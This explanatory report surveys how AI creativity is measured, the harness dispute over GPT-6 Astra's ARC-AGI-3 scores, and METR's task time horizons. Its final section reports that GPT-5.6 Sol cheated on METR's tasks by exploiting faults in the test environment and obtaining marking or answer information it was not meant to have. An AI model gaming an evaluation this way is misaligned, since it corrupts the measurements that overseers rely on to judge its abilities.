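Most creativity researchers require more than originality. In what Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger (2012) called the standard definition, a creative product must be both original and effective. "Effective" can mean useful, valuable or fitting, depending on the task. The definition is attractive mainly because it excludes both nonsense and competent cliché, so the sentence about buttering Tuesday doesn't count as creative, however unusual its wording is.

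Turning the definition into a number is harder, as Kim and Runco discuss in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Suppose a piece of nonsense scores 1 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, and a decent answer scores 0.5 for each. Averaging gives both of them 0.5. Multiplying gives the nonsense 0 and the decent answer 0.25, which respects the requirement that a creative product have both qualities. *CreativeBench* (2026) takes the average of quality multiplied by novelty across a model's solutions. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which also multiplies the two scores but lets the evaluator decide how much each should count:

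creativity = originalityʷ × effectiveness¹⁻ʷ

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Someone judging surreal poetry might give originality more weight than someone judging designs for a bridge.

Measuring novelty separately can still be useful, because a developer who sees a low combined score can't tell whether the model's ideas are unoriginal or just bad. *GENIE* (2026) goes further and scores individual features of a text, because a single novelty score doesn't show which ones are new.

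### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, which produces an idea new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which produces an idea nobody has had before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees shows psychological creativity, although mathematicians have known the result for more than two thousand years. The child's discovery is useful evidence for someone studying how minds produce ideas, but a patent examiner needs to know whether anyone has had the idea before.

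Checking historical novelty means searching everything people have thought of, which is nearly impossible outside a few fields. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, therefore study psychological creativity, which they say can be checked with only a record of the model's earlier behaviour. They add that the gap between the two is shrinking as models absorb more of what people have written.

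A model could pick up an idea in training and first use it in an answer years later. An evaluator who checked only the model's earlier answers would think the idea was new to the model, but we wouldn't credit a person with an idea they had read in a book. Evaluators therefore have to say whether "new to the model" means absent from its training data or only from its earlier answers.

Novelty scores also depend on how different an idea must be to count as new. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), models score between 0.84 and 0.96 for novelty when each exact modification counts separately, but between 0.22 and 0.48 when novelty depends on which variable they change. A model that tried one setting at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 could be credited with three ideas under the first definition but only one under the second. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measures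 historical novelty separately from novelty relative to an AI agent's own attempts.

Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) also divides creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational forms. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, such as setting a sea shanty to a jazz rhythm. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style, such as a new twelve-bar blues. The style's conventions form what Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the conventions themselves, as composers did when they abandoned musical keys. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes the deepest cases of creativity as thoughts that a person's existing conceptual spaces had made impossible.

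*CreativeBench* scores two of these forms of creativity. For combinational creativity, it measures how far the solution to a combined problem departs from the solutions to the original problems. For exploratory creativity, it adds a constraint and measures how far the new solution departs from the one the model gave without it. These distances show that an answer is different, but not how the model arrived at it. Transformational creativity is especially hard to establish from answers alone. In Sun and colleagues' mathematics problems, for example, a model sometimes solved a supposedly transformative problem with its old method.

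### The process as well as the product

Some researchers think that examining a product isn't enough to determine whether it is creative. If the random-word program that Harding and Sharadin imagined happened to produce a good poem, readers might enjoy it as much as a poet's work, but most people would hesitate to call the program creative.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, observe that philosophical views on whether a model is creative can depend on whether the product or the process is judged. If only the text matters, a model's writing can arguably be as creative as a person's. Those who also consider the process, the maker and the maker's surroundings have reached the opposite conclusion. Boden thinks that whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer.

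Albalak and colleagues give a more practical reason to care about process. Training a model to imitate its best answers makes those answers more likely to recur, and they stop being new as they are repeated. They call this the creative paradox. They instead train a separate model to write short guidance for each request, called a primer, and give it to an answering model that they leave unchanged. A primer might be an instruction to look for a particular contradiction, but not a finished answer.

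A reader who wants a good story may reasonably consider the process irrelevant. Even Albalak and colleagues judge their method by the quality and variety of the answers it produces. Their results can show that a process is useful, but not that it is creative in a sense that goes beyond what it produces.

### What expert writers made of unfamiliar phrases

Expert judgement is the traditional way to apply the standard definition, since experts can assess originality and fit at the same time. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, used expert judgement to test n-gram novelty. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker*, each about 400 words long, and had two language models write 50 more from summaries of them. They chose OLMo and OLMo-2 because measuring n-gram novelty accurately requires the training data, which the developers of these models publish.

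One measure of novelty is a form of perplexity. For each word, software finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training data and checks how often the word follows that run. An expression scores high if its words rarely follow the runs before them.

Three professional writers from a pool of 26 read each passage. For each selected expression, they judged whether it made sense on its own, whether it fitted the passage, and whether it was unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Including a small follow-up on newer models, the study collected 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions.

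The odds that a writer would find an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, so a chance of 5% would rise to about 9%. But when writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, they still found them not creative about 91% of the time.

That figure sounds worse for n-gram novelty than it is, because creative expressions are rare. The writers marked the selected expressions as original in only 7% of their annotations. If a perfect measure selected a quarter of those annotations, at least 72% of its selections would still not be creative. Stronger evidence against n-gram novelty is that about a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average on it. One example is "Even when you're here, you're not here", which works by describing emotional distance in ordinary words.

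As n-gram novelty rose, the two OLMo models' expressions became less likely to fit the passage, while the human authors' expressions showed no such trend. For OLMo-2, the odds of fitting fell by about 38% with each standard deviation increase in novelty. This is a correlation, but it gives developers reason to be wary of training a model to maximise n-gram novelty.

In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote five passages. The odds that a writer would find an expression creative were about half as high for the models' expressions as for those of human authors. Because there were so few passages, the true difference could be anywhere from slight to large.

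The writers also disagreed a good deal about which expressions were original. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.78, using a statistic chosen because traditional ones are unreliable when one answer is rare. That score corresponds to two writers giving the same answer about 89% of the time, but two people who each marked 7% of the expressions at random would agree about 87% of the time. The 91% figure therefore reflects individual readers' reactions more than a standard that experts share.

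### Asking a model to be the judge

A language model can also act as the judge. The evaluator gives it a text and a definition or scoring guide, and it returns a score or picks out examples. This is much cheaper than hiring writers and, unlike counting n-grams, can take context into account. The evaluator has to check whether the model's judgements match those of people.

Saakyan and colleagues asked models to find the expressions that the writers had considered original. They scored the results with F1, which reaches 100 only if the model finds every expression the writers marked and adds no others. GPT-5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored about 41, while picking expressions at random scored about 10. The models did much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit the passage. GPT-5 scored about 14 on that task, and random picking scored about 2. The writers disagreed with one another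 so much that no judge could have come close to 100 on either task.

They then tried GPT-5 on a different collection of passages, for which expert writers had chosen between human and machine imitations of famous authors. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more original expressions per word. The Creativity Index predicted their preferences slightly less well, and adding it to GPT-5's scores didn't improve the prediction. The gap between the two measures was small enough that another set of passages could reverse it.

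### When the words must also fit

Tests of word distance can also reward nonsense. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used the Divergent Association Task to compare 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary-like database. No model beat the random program at any setting tested. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 outscored people on the same test, so if the score measured creativity, the random program would rank above both GPT-4 and people.

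When Nakajima and colleagues also told models the name of the test and asked them to maximise their scores, most models scored higher. They take this as further evidence that the test measures something other than creativity. A safety evaluator might see the same result as better elicitation, because the models could produce more distant words than they did when asked normally. Both views can be right if the test measures a real ability to find unrelated words and that ability is only a small part of creativity.

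They therefore designed a conditional version of the task, in which the ten nouns must differ from one another but also relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. The score for distance stays the same, and a second score measures how well each word fits the cue:

fit = 100 × (1 + cos θ)

This time θ is the angle between the vectors for the cue and the answer. A model qualifies if its average fit over 539 cues is clearly better than that of random words. Qualifying models are ranked by the distance between their words.

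| | Original task | Conditional task |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Score at least as high as any model | Furthest apart, but fail to fit the cue |
| Smaller, faster models | Below or level with random words | Generally the highest scores |
| Larger, more advanced models | Below or level with random words | Closer fit to the cue, with less distance between words |

The conditional task deals with the random program, but the finding that smaller models are more creative depends on how the score combines distance and fit. Models that reach a minimum fit are ranked by distance alone. Every model reached it, so differences in fit did not affect the ranking. Suppose one model scores 85 for distance and 120 for fit, and another scores 75 and 140. If the minimum fit is 110, the first model ranks higher. If the minimum is 130, only the second qualifies. Nakajima and colleagues also plot the two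 scores against each other, and no model does best on both.

The software used to represent words as vectors can also change how models rank. Nakajima and colleagues tried four programs, and three ranked the models in much the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. The ranking from the fourth, BERT, did not correlate significantly with the others. The researchers suspect that BERT's vectors cluster in a few directions, which makes the angles between them less informative.

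Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training larger models to be helpful and safe makes their answers more fitting but less varied. They haven't tested this by changing the training, and larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways. The task covers only lists of nouns, so a model that does well on it might still write a dull story.

### How far automatic measures agree with readers

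Tutone and colleagues compared automatic measures with ordinary readers' opinions of whole stories. They collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who or what had written each story, 115 people gave 441 sets of ratings. They scored stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions:

- authenticity, meaning a genuine and personal voice
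- effectiveness, meaning how well the story achieves its aim
- elaboration, meaning detail and depth
- fluency, meaning smooth language and a natural flow of ideas
- flexibility, meaning variety of themes or viewpoints
- novelty, meaning a fresh central idea
- originality, meaning an approach that is rare among texts on the topic
- surprise, meaning unexpected turns
- usefulness, meaning relevance to the request
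- value, meaning literary or emotional worth
- creativity overall

None of the seven automatic measures was a good substitute for the readers' ratings. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with the readers' ratings of creativity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost every dimension, so readers tended to rate more predictable text slightly higher. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammatical structure and elaboration.

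The language model Llama 3.3 rated the same stories using the same definitions. Its average scores were close to the maximum, particularly for stories by other models.

| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama 3.3: human stories | Llama 3.3: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
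| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers rated AI stories clearly higher than human ones only for authenticity and elaboration, whereas Llama 3.3 rated them higher on all eleven dimensions. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 hadn't written any of the stories, so the result shows a preference for AI writing in general. Llama 3.3 gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so those scores can't distinguish between them. On the human stories, the correlation between its scores and readers' scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its creativity ratings also seem to measure something different from readers' ratings, since they followed elaboration most closely and had no significant relationship with surprise.

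Some of the disagreement may come from the readers' ratings. Each story had only about two raters on average, and people's tastes differ. In classical test theory, random error in the ratings limits how well anything can correlate with them. If only 40% of the variation in the ratings reflected lasting differences between stories, even a perfect measure would correlate with them at no more than about 0.63. Also, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers and every story was available in Italian translation, so many readers may have judged different wording from the English original.

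These results are compatible with Saakyan and colleagues' more encouraging ones because the two teams tested different models on different tasks. GPT-5 was used to find original expressions, and its results matched some expert preferences. Llama 3.3 was used to rate whole stories, and its ratings mostly failed to match the public's. Neither result shows how well another model would do at another task.

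In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), at the company Springboards.ai, had 678 people in advertising and marketing make 11,012 choices between pairs of campaign ideas from 16 models. They then gave the same pairs to three model judges, each with three sets of instructions. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the models and the professionals' ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, instructions and type of task. With 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, and 22 of the 27 correlations were below that.

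The professionals would prefer the top-ranked model to the bottom-ranked one only about 61% of the time, so part of their ranking is probably noise that no judge could reproduce. A language model also marked the models' answers to tasks adapted from standard creativity tests, such as listing clever uses for a bicycle tube. These scores were no better guide to the professionals' ranking, with correlations from −0.10 to 0.33 across three types of task.

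### One original answer, many similar ones

Most of these measures assess one answer at a time, so they can miss a lack of variety. Suppose a hundred people each ask a model for a story about a lost key, and every story is about a lighthouse keeper whose key unlocks the sea. An expert who read only one story might call it original, and would notice the repetition only after reading others.

This can happen because a model usually has no record of its conversations with other users. If training has made a few highly rated ideas much more probable than the rest, the model will keep producing them. If it gave ten users one idea each, chosen at random from five equally likely ideas, the group would receive only about 4.5 different ideas on average, however good each idea was.

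Bhat and colleagues treat variety as a separate requirement. They had each model answer the same request ten times and measured the average distance in meaning between its answers. Albalak and colleagues define a creative system as one that reliably produces good answers that differ from a set of reference answers and from one another.

The researchers tested their primers by collecting 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and grouping the answers that said essentially the same thing. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced about 18 distinct answers per request. With primers from a model trained to encourage unusual answers, it produced about 45, of which about 23 also met minimum standards for quality and for difference from its usual answers. Another version, trained directly to give good, varied and unusual answers, produced about 33 distinct answers, but only about 8 met both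 standards. The primed model therefore produced about 1.4 times as many distinct answers as the directly trained one, but almost three times as many that met both standards.

The results also offer some support for the creative paradox. When Albalak and colleagues gave the direct method eight times as many sample answers to learn from, the number of distinct answers it produced per request fell from about 33 to about 25, and their quality fell too. This evidence comes from one training method on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which also produced the reference answers. An answer that was unusual for that model could therefore still be commonplace to everyone else.

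The primers also worked on four commercial models that had played no part in the training, producing 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with no loss of quality. The models' usual repetitiveness was therefore at least partly due to propensity, and a test that used only ordinary prompts would have underestimated their capability to give varied answers.

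## Whether the software around a model counts as part of it

Like a prompt, a harness can change a model's results without changing the model, because it controls how much of its earlier work the model can use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores come from ARC Prize, and the disagreement is about which one describes the model.

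### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. Following Chollet's definition of intelligence, it measures how efficiently a player masters an unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already worked out. ARC Prize has published 25 games and keeps the rest private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, known as the semi-private set.

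The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Reasoning and other internal work don't count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize caps the score for each level at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. It then averages the level scores for each game, weighting each by its level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1.

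Suppose a model completes the first four levels of a five-level game, taking twice the baseline each time, and fails the fifth. Its score is 25% × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or about 17%. Even if it had beaten the baseline on all four levels, it could have scored at most 67%, because a further cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

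### Two ways of remembering

The two harnesses differ in what they carry forward from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and keeps any notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the reasoning that the model writes before each reply, which is hidden from users, and condenses long histories so that the model can continue.

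ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
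| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra does almost as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, compared with about $26,100 for the 62.7% run. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

Oddly, Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so some of the difference may be chance. With private reasoning turned off, the model may also have done more of its working in its visible replies, which the Standard harness preserves. Comparing the notes from the two runs would help test this explanation.

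### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had raised the issue of memory two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems with the harness that its researchers found by looking through the model's games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

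The researchers then built a harness with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. According to OpenAI, this was because the model no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn.

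This is good evidence that the original harness was holding the model back, but OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings. With reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If a model writes no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to retain, so better handling of the long history may explain much of the gain, at least for Astra.

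### What each side wants to measure

ARC Prize originally wanted to exclude harnesses from its official results, because it aimed to measure a model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who built software for it. Its paper supports this with an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had designed the harness around a few public games, and its benefits didn't extend to every new game.

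That result is a good reason to exclude software designed for the games, but a much weaker reason to exclude general memory features, which contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer.

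ARC Prize still wants a condition that is the same for every provider. A shared interface makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to play but leaves it to choose what to write down. Choosing what to record is a useful skill to test, and ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for object positions and the order of planned moves.

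OpenAI replies that a test should match the way people use a model. It trains its models to draw on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature, so a harness that removes it tests them differently from how they run in OpenAI's products. A shared interface may also favour some companies. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation may still be right.

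But if every company used its own memory features, a better score could come from better memory software instead of a better model. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but thought it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately.

Neither harness fully matches the conditions of the human tests. People could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which a model under the Standard harness can do only through its notes. But the Standard harness also gives models a scratch pad, which people did not have.

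The Standard harness measures how well a model can play when it has to choose what to remember and write it down, while the Provider Adapter measures how well it can play with the memory its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter result matters more to a customer who can use the same features. Harding and Sharadin would treat either harness as a background condition, because the model's parameters stay the same. On their account, the 99.9% result is good evidence of what the model itself can do, since the adapter supplies no solutions.

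Tools for writing and running code are harder to classify. In another harness, Astra wrote its own programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because human testers could not run code. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims that its harness let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solve every level using basic file and programming tools. Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's official test.

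### Scores that don't belong together

When OpenAI released Astra, many news reports compared its score of 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness, so the comparison combined the effects of a new model and a new harness. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, while the reported scores implied a thirteenfold increase.

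The scores behind the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, also came from different sets of games. OpenAI's figure came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones, and there is no reliable way to convert between them. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its later testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones under the official harness, which fits the earlier description, but one model's scores aren't enough to show which description is right.

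Even scores from the same harness and games don't show why a newer model does better. Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, because the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but doesn't prove that it happened. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar puzzles, because it released the model after the format became public.

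### What counts as human level

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers completed each one, not that a typical person can complete them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. All 10 people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

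Scoring 100% is a separate standard that requires a model to complete every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This is compatible with people solving every game, because a tester gets no credit for an unfinished level and loses much of the credit for a slow one.

The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. In the game that 2 of 14 people solved, the ninth and last level carries 20% of the weight. The two people who finished it set its baseline, and the other 12 get no credit for it.

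ARC Prize originally set the baseline at the second-best player's number of actions, but later changed it to the median to reduce the influence of luck and unusually good runs. When the number of players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and a model takes 30. The model scores 64% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. ARC Prize reports that switching to the median and raising the cap on a level from 100% to 115% together added only about half a percentage point to human and AI scores overall, so the effect is usually much smaller than in this example.

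Astra scores 62.7% under the Standard harness, which is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester but well below 100%, so whether it reaches "human level" depends on the human standard used. The comparison with the average tester is rough because Astra's score comes from the semi-private games.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra is now more action-efficient than humans on these games, but doesn't claim that it is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

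### Testing every model both ways

ARC Prize could separate the effect of the harness from differences between models by running models from several companies under both harnesses, on the same games and more than once. If they all gained about as much as Astra, the Standard harness would lower every model's score without changing the ranking much. If models trained to use their earlier reasoning gained far more than the others, the Standard harness would be putting them at a disadvantage. Testing each model with neither memory feature, with each one separately and with both would show which feature matters. Harder games may be necessary, because models that all score close to 100% are difficult to rank.

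The closest comparison of this kind since September is a table in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026). It lists unverified scores on the public games, with provider adapters, of 99.99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 99.9% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The GPT-5.5 figure is hard to believe, because the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on those games with OpenAI's two memory settings. According to TNW, OpenAI's launch post gave 99.99% as Astra's score, so Banwait may have listed it under the wrong model.

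Banwait also tested another part of the harness, the format in which the model receives the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing the opening level of one game when it received the grid as a table of numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. The human baseline is about 10 actions.

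Banwait concludes that models struggle mainly with perception, not planning, whereas ARC Prize had concluded in its paper, from the Duke experiment, that perception wasn't what limited them. Banwait tried each condition only once, on one easy level, so the result can't outweigh the earlier evidence. But the Duke harness let the model use code to extract information from its history, so its success doesn't show that a model can read the grid equally well without that help. A fairer test of the two explanations would give several models the same games as numbers and as pictures, with the same memory features and no code.

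## What counts as success: reliability, rule-breaking and quality of work

In ARC-AGI-3, the rules of each game determine whether a player has completed a level. Most of the work that people want from AI has no such rules, so evaluators have to decide how often a model must succeed, whether it may break the rules to do so, and whether its work has to satisfy a person or only an automatic test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how METR treated rule-breaking.

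Those hours are a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes people about three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes them about eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most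 of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. The formula closely resembles those used in item response theory, with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty.

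The fitted curve can differ from the raw results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks lasting one to two hours. Its estimated 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours and those failures pulled the curve down.

A horizon also depends on whose time METR counts. The professionals it hires are new to the code they work on, as a freelancer would be. On a few problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 90 minutes might take a maintainer 5 to 18 minutes. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are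 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

### How often a model has to succeed

In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* discusses the 80% figure.

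Two points are enough to fix the curve, so anyone can extend it to stricter standards. At 50% the odds of success are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. The steepness follows from how many doublings of task length separate the two horizons:

doublings from 3.1 to 16 hours = log₂(16 / 3.1) ≈ 2.37

*β* = ln 4 / 2.37 ≈ 0.585

This is close to the average of roughly 0.6 that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the models in the original study. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, so the task has to be much shorter:

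doublings from the 99% horizon to 16 hours = ln 99 / 0.585 ≈ 7.85

99% horizon = 16 hours / 2^7.85 ≈ 4 minutes

| Success rate | Horizon on this curve | A use that could justify the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Following progress over time; drafts that someone can check quickly |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | Delegated work that a person checks and sometimes redoes |
| 98% | About 10 minutes | Work where errors are costly or hard to notice |
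| 99% | About 4 minutes | The same work in larger amounts, with less checking |

The last two horizons are illustrations, not measurements. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and that the 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the 80% horizon is held at 3 hours 6 minutes, a 50% horizon of 8.5 hours implies a 99% horizon of 18 minutes, and a 50% horizon of 55 hours implies one of 14 seconds. The higher 50% horizon gives a lower 99% horizon because it makes the curve flatter. METR warns of a milder version of this problem at 80%, since a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately.

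METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model could pass only 98% of them, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

The choice of success rate has mattered little so far for tracking progress. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but both doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The choice matters a great deal to an employer who wants to give an AI a morning's work. METR thinks that tasks where reliability is critical or mistakes are hard to detect are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

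Someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success may need a success rate far below 50%, but how much repetition helps depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If a model had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would raise the share of these tasks it solved at least once to about two-thirds, and then might add little. However, it made only about six attempts at each task, which are too few to rule out a low success rate on the tasks it never solved.

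### When a model breaks the rules

METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The model sometimes obtained information about the marking or the expected answer that it wasn't meant to have. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

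| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out that the model scores either slightly below Mythos Preview or far above it. Even the lower placing is uncertain, because its interval of 5 to 40 hours overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's.

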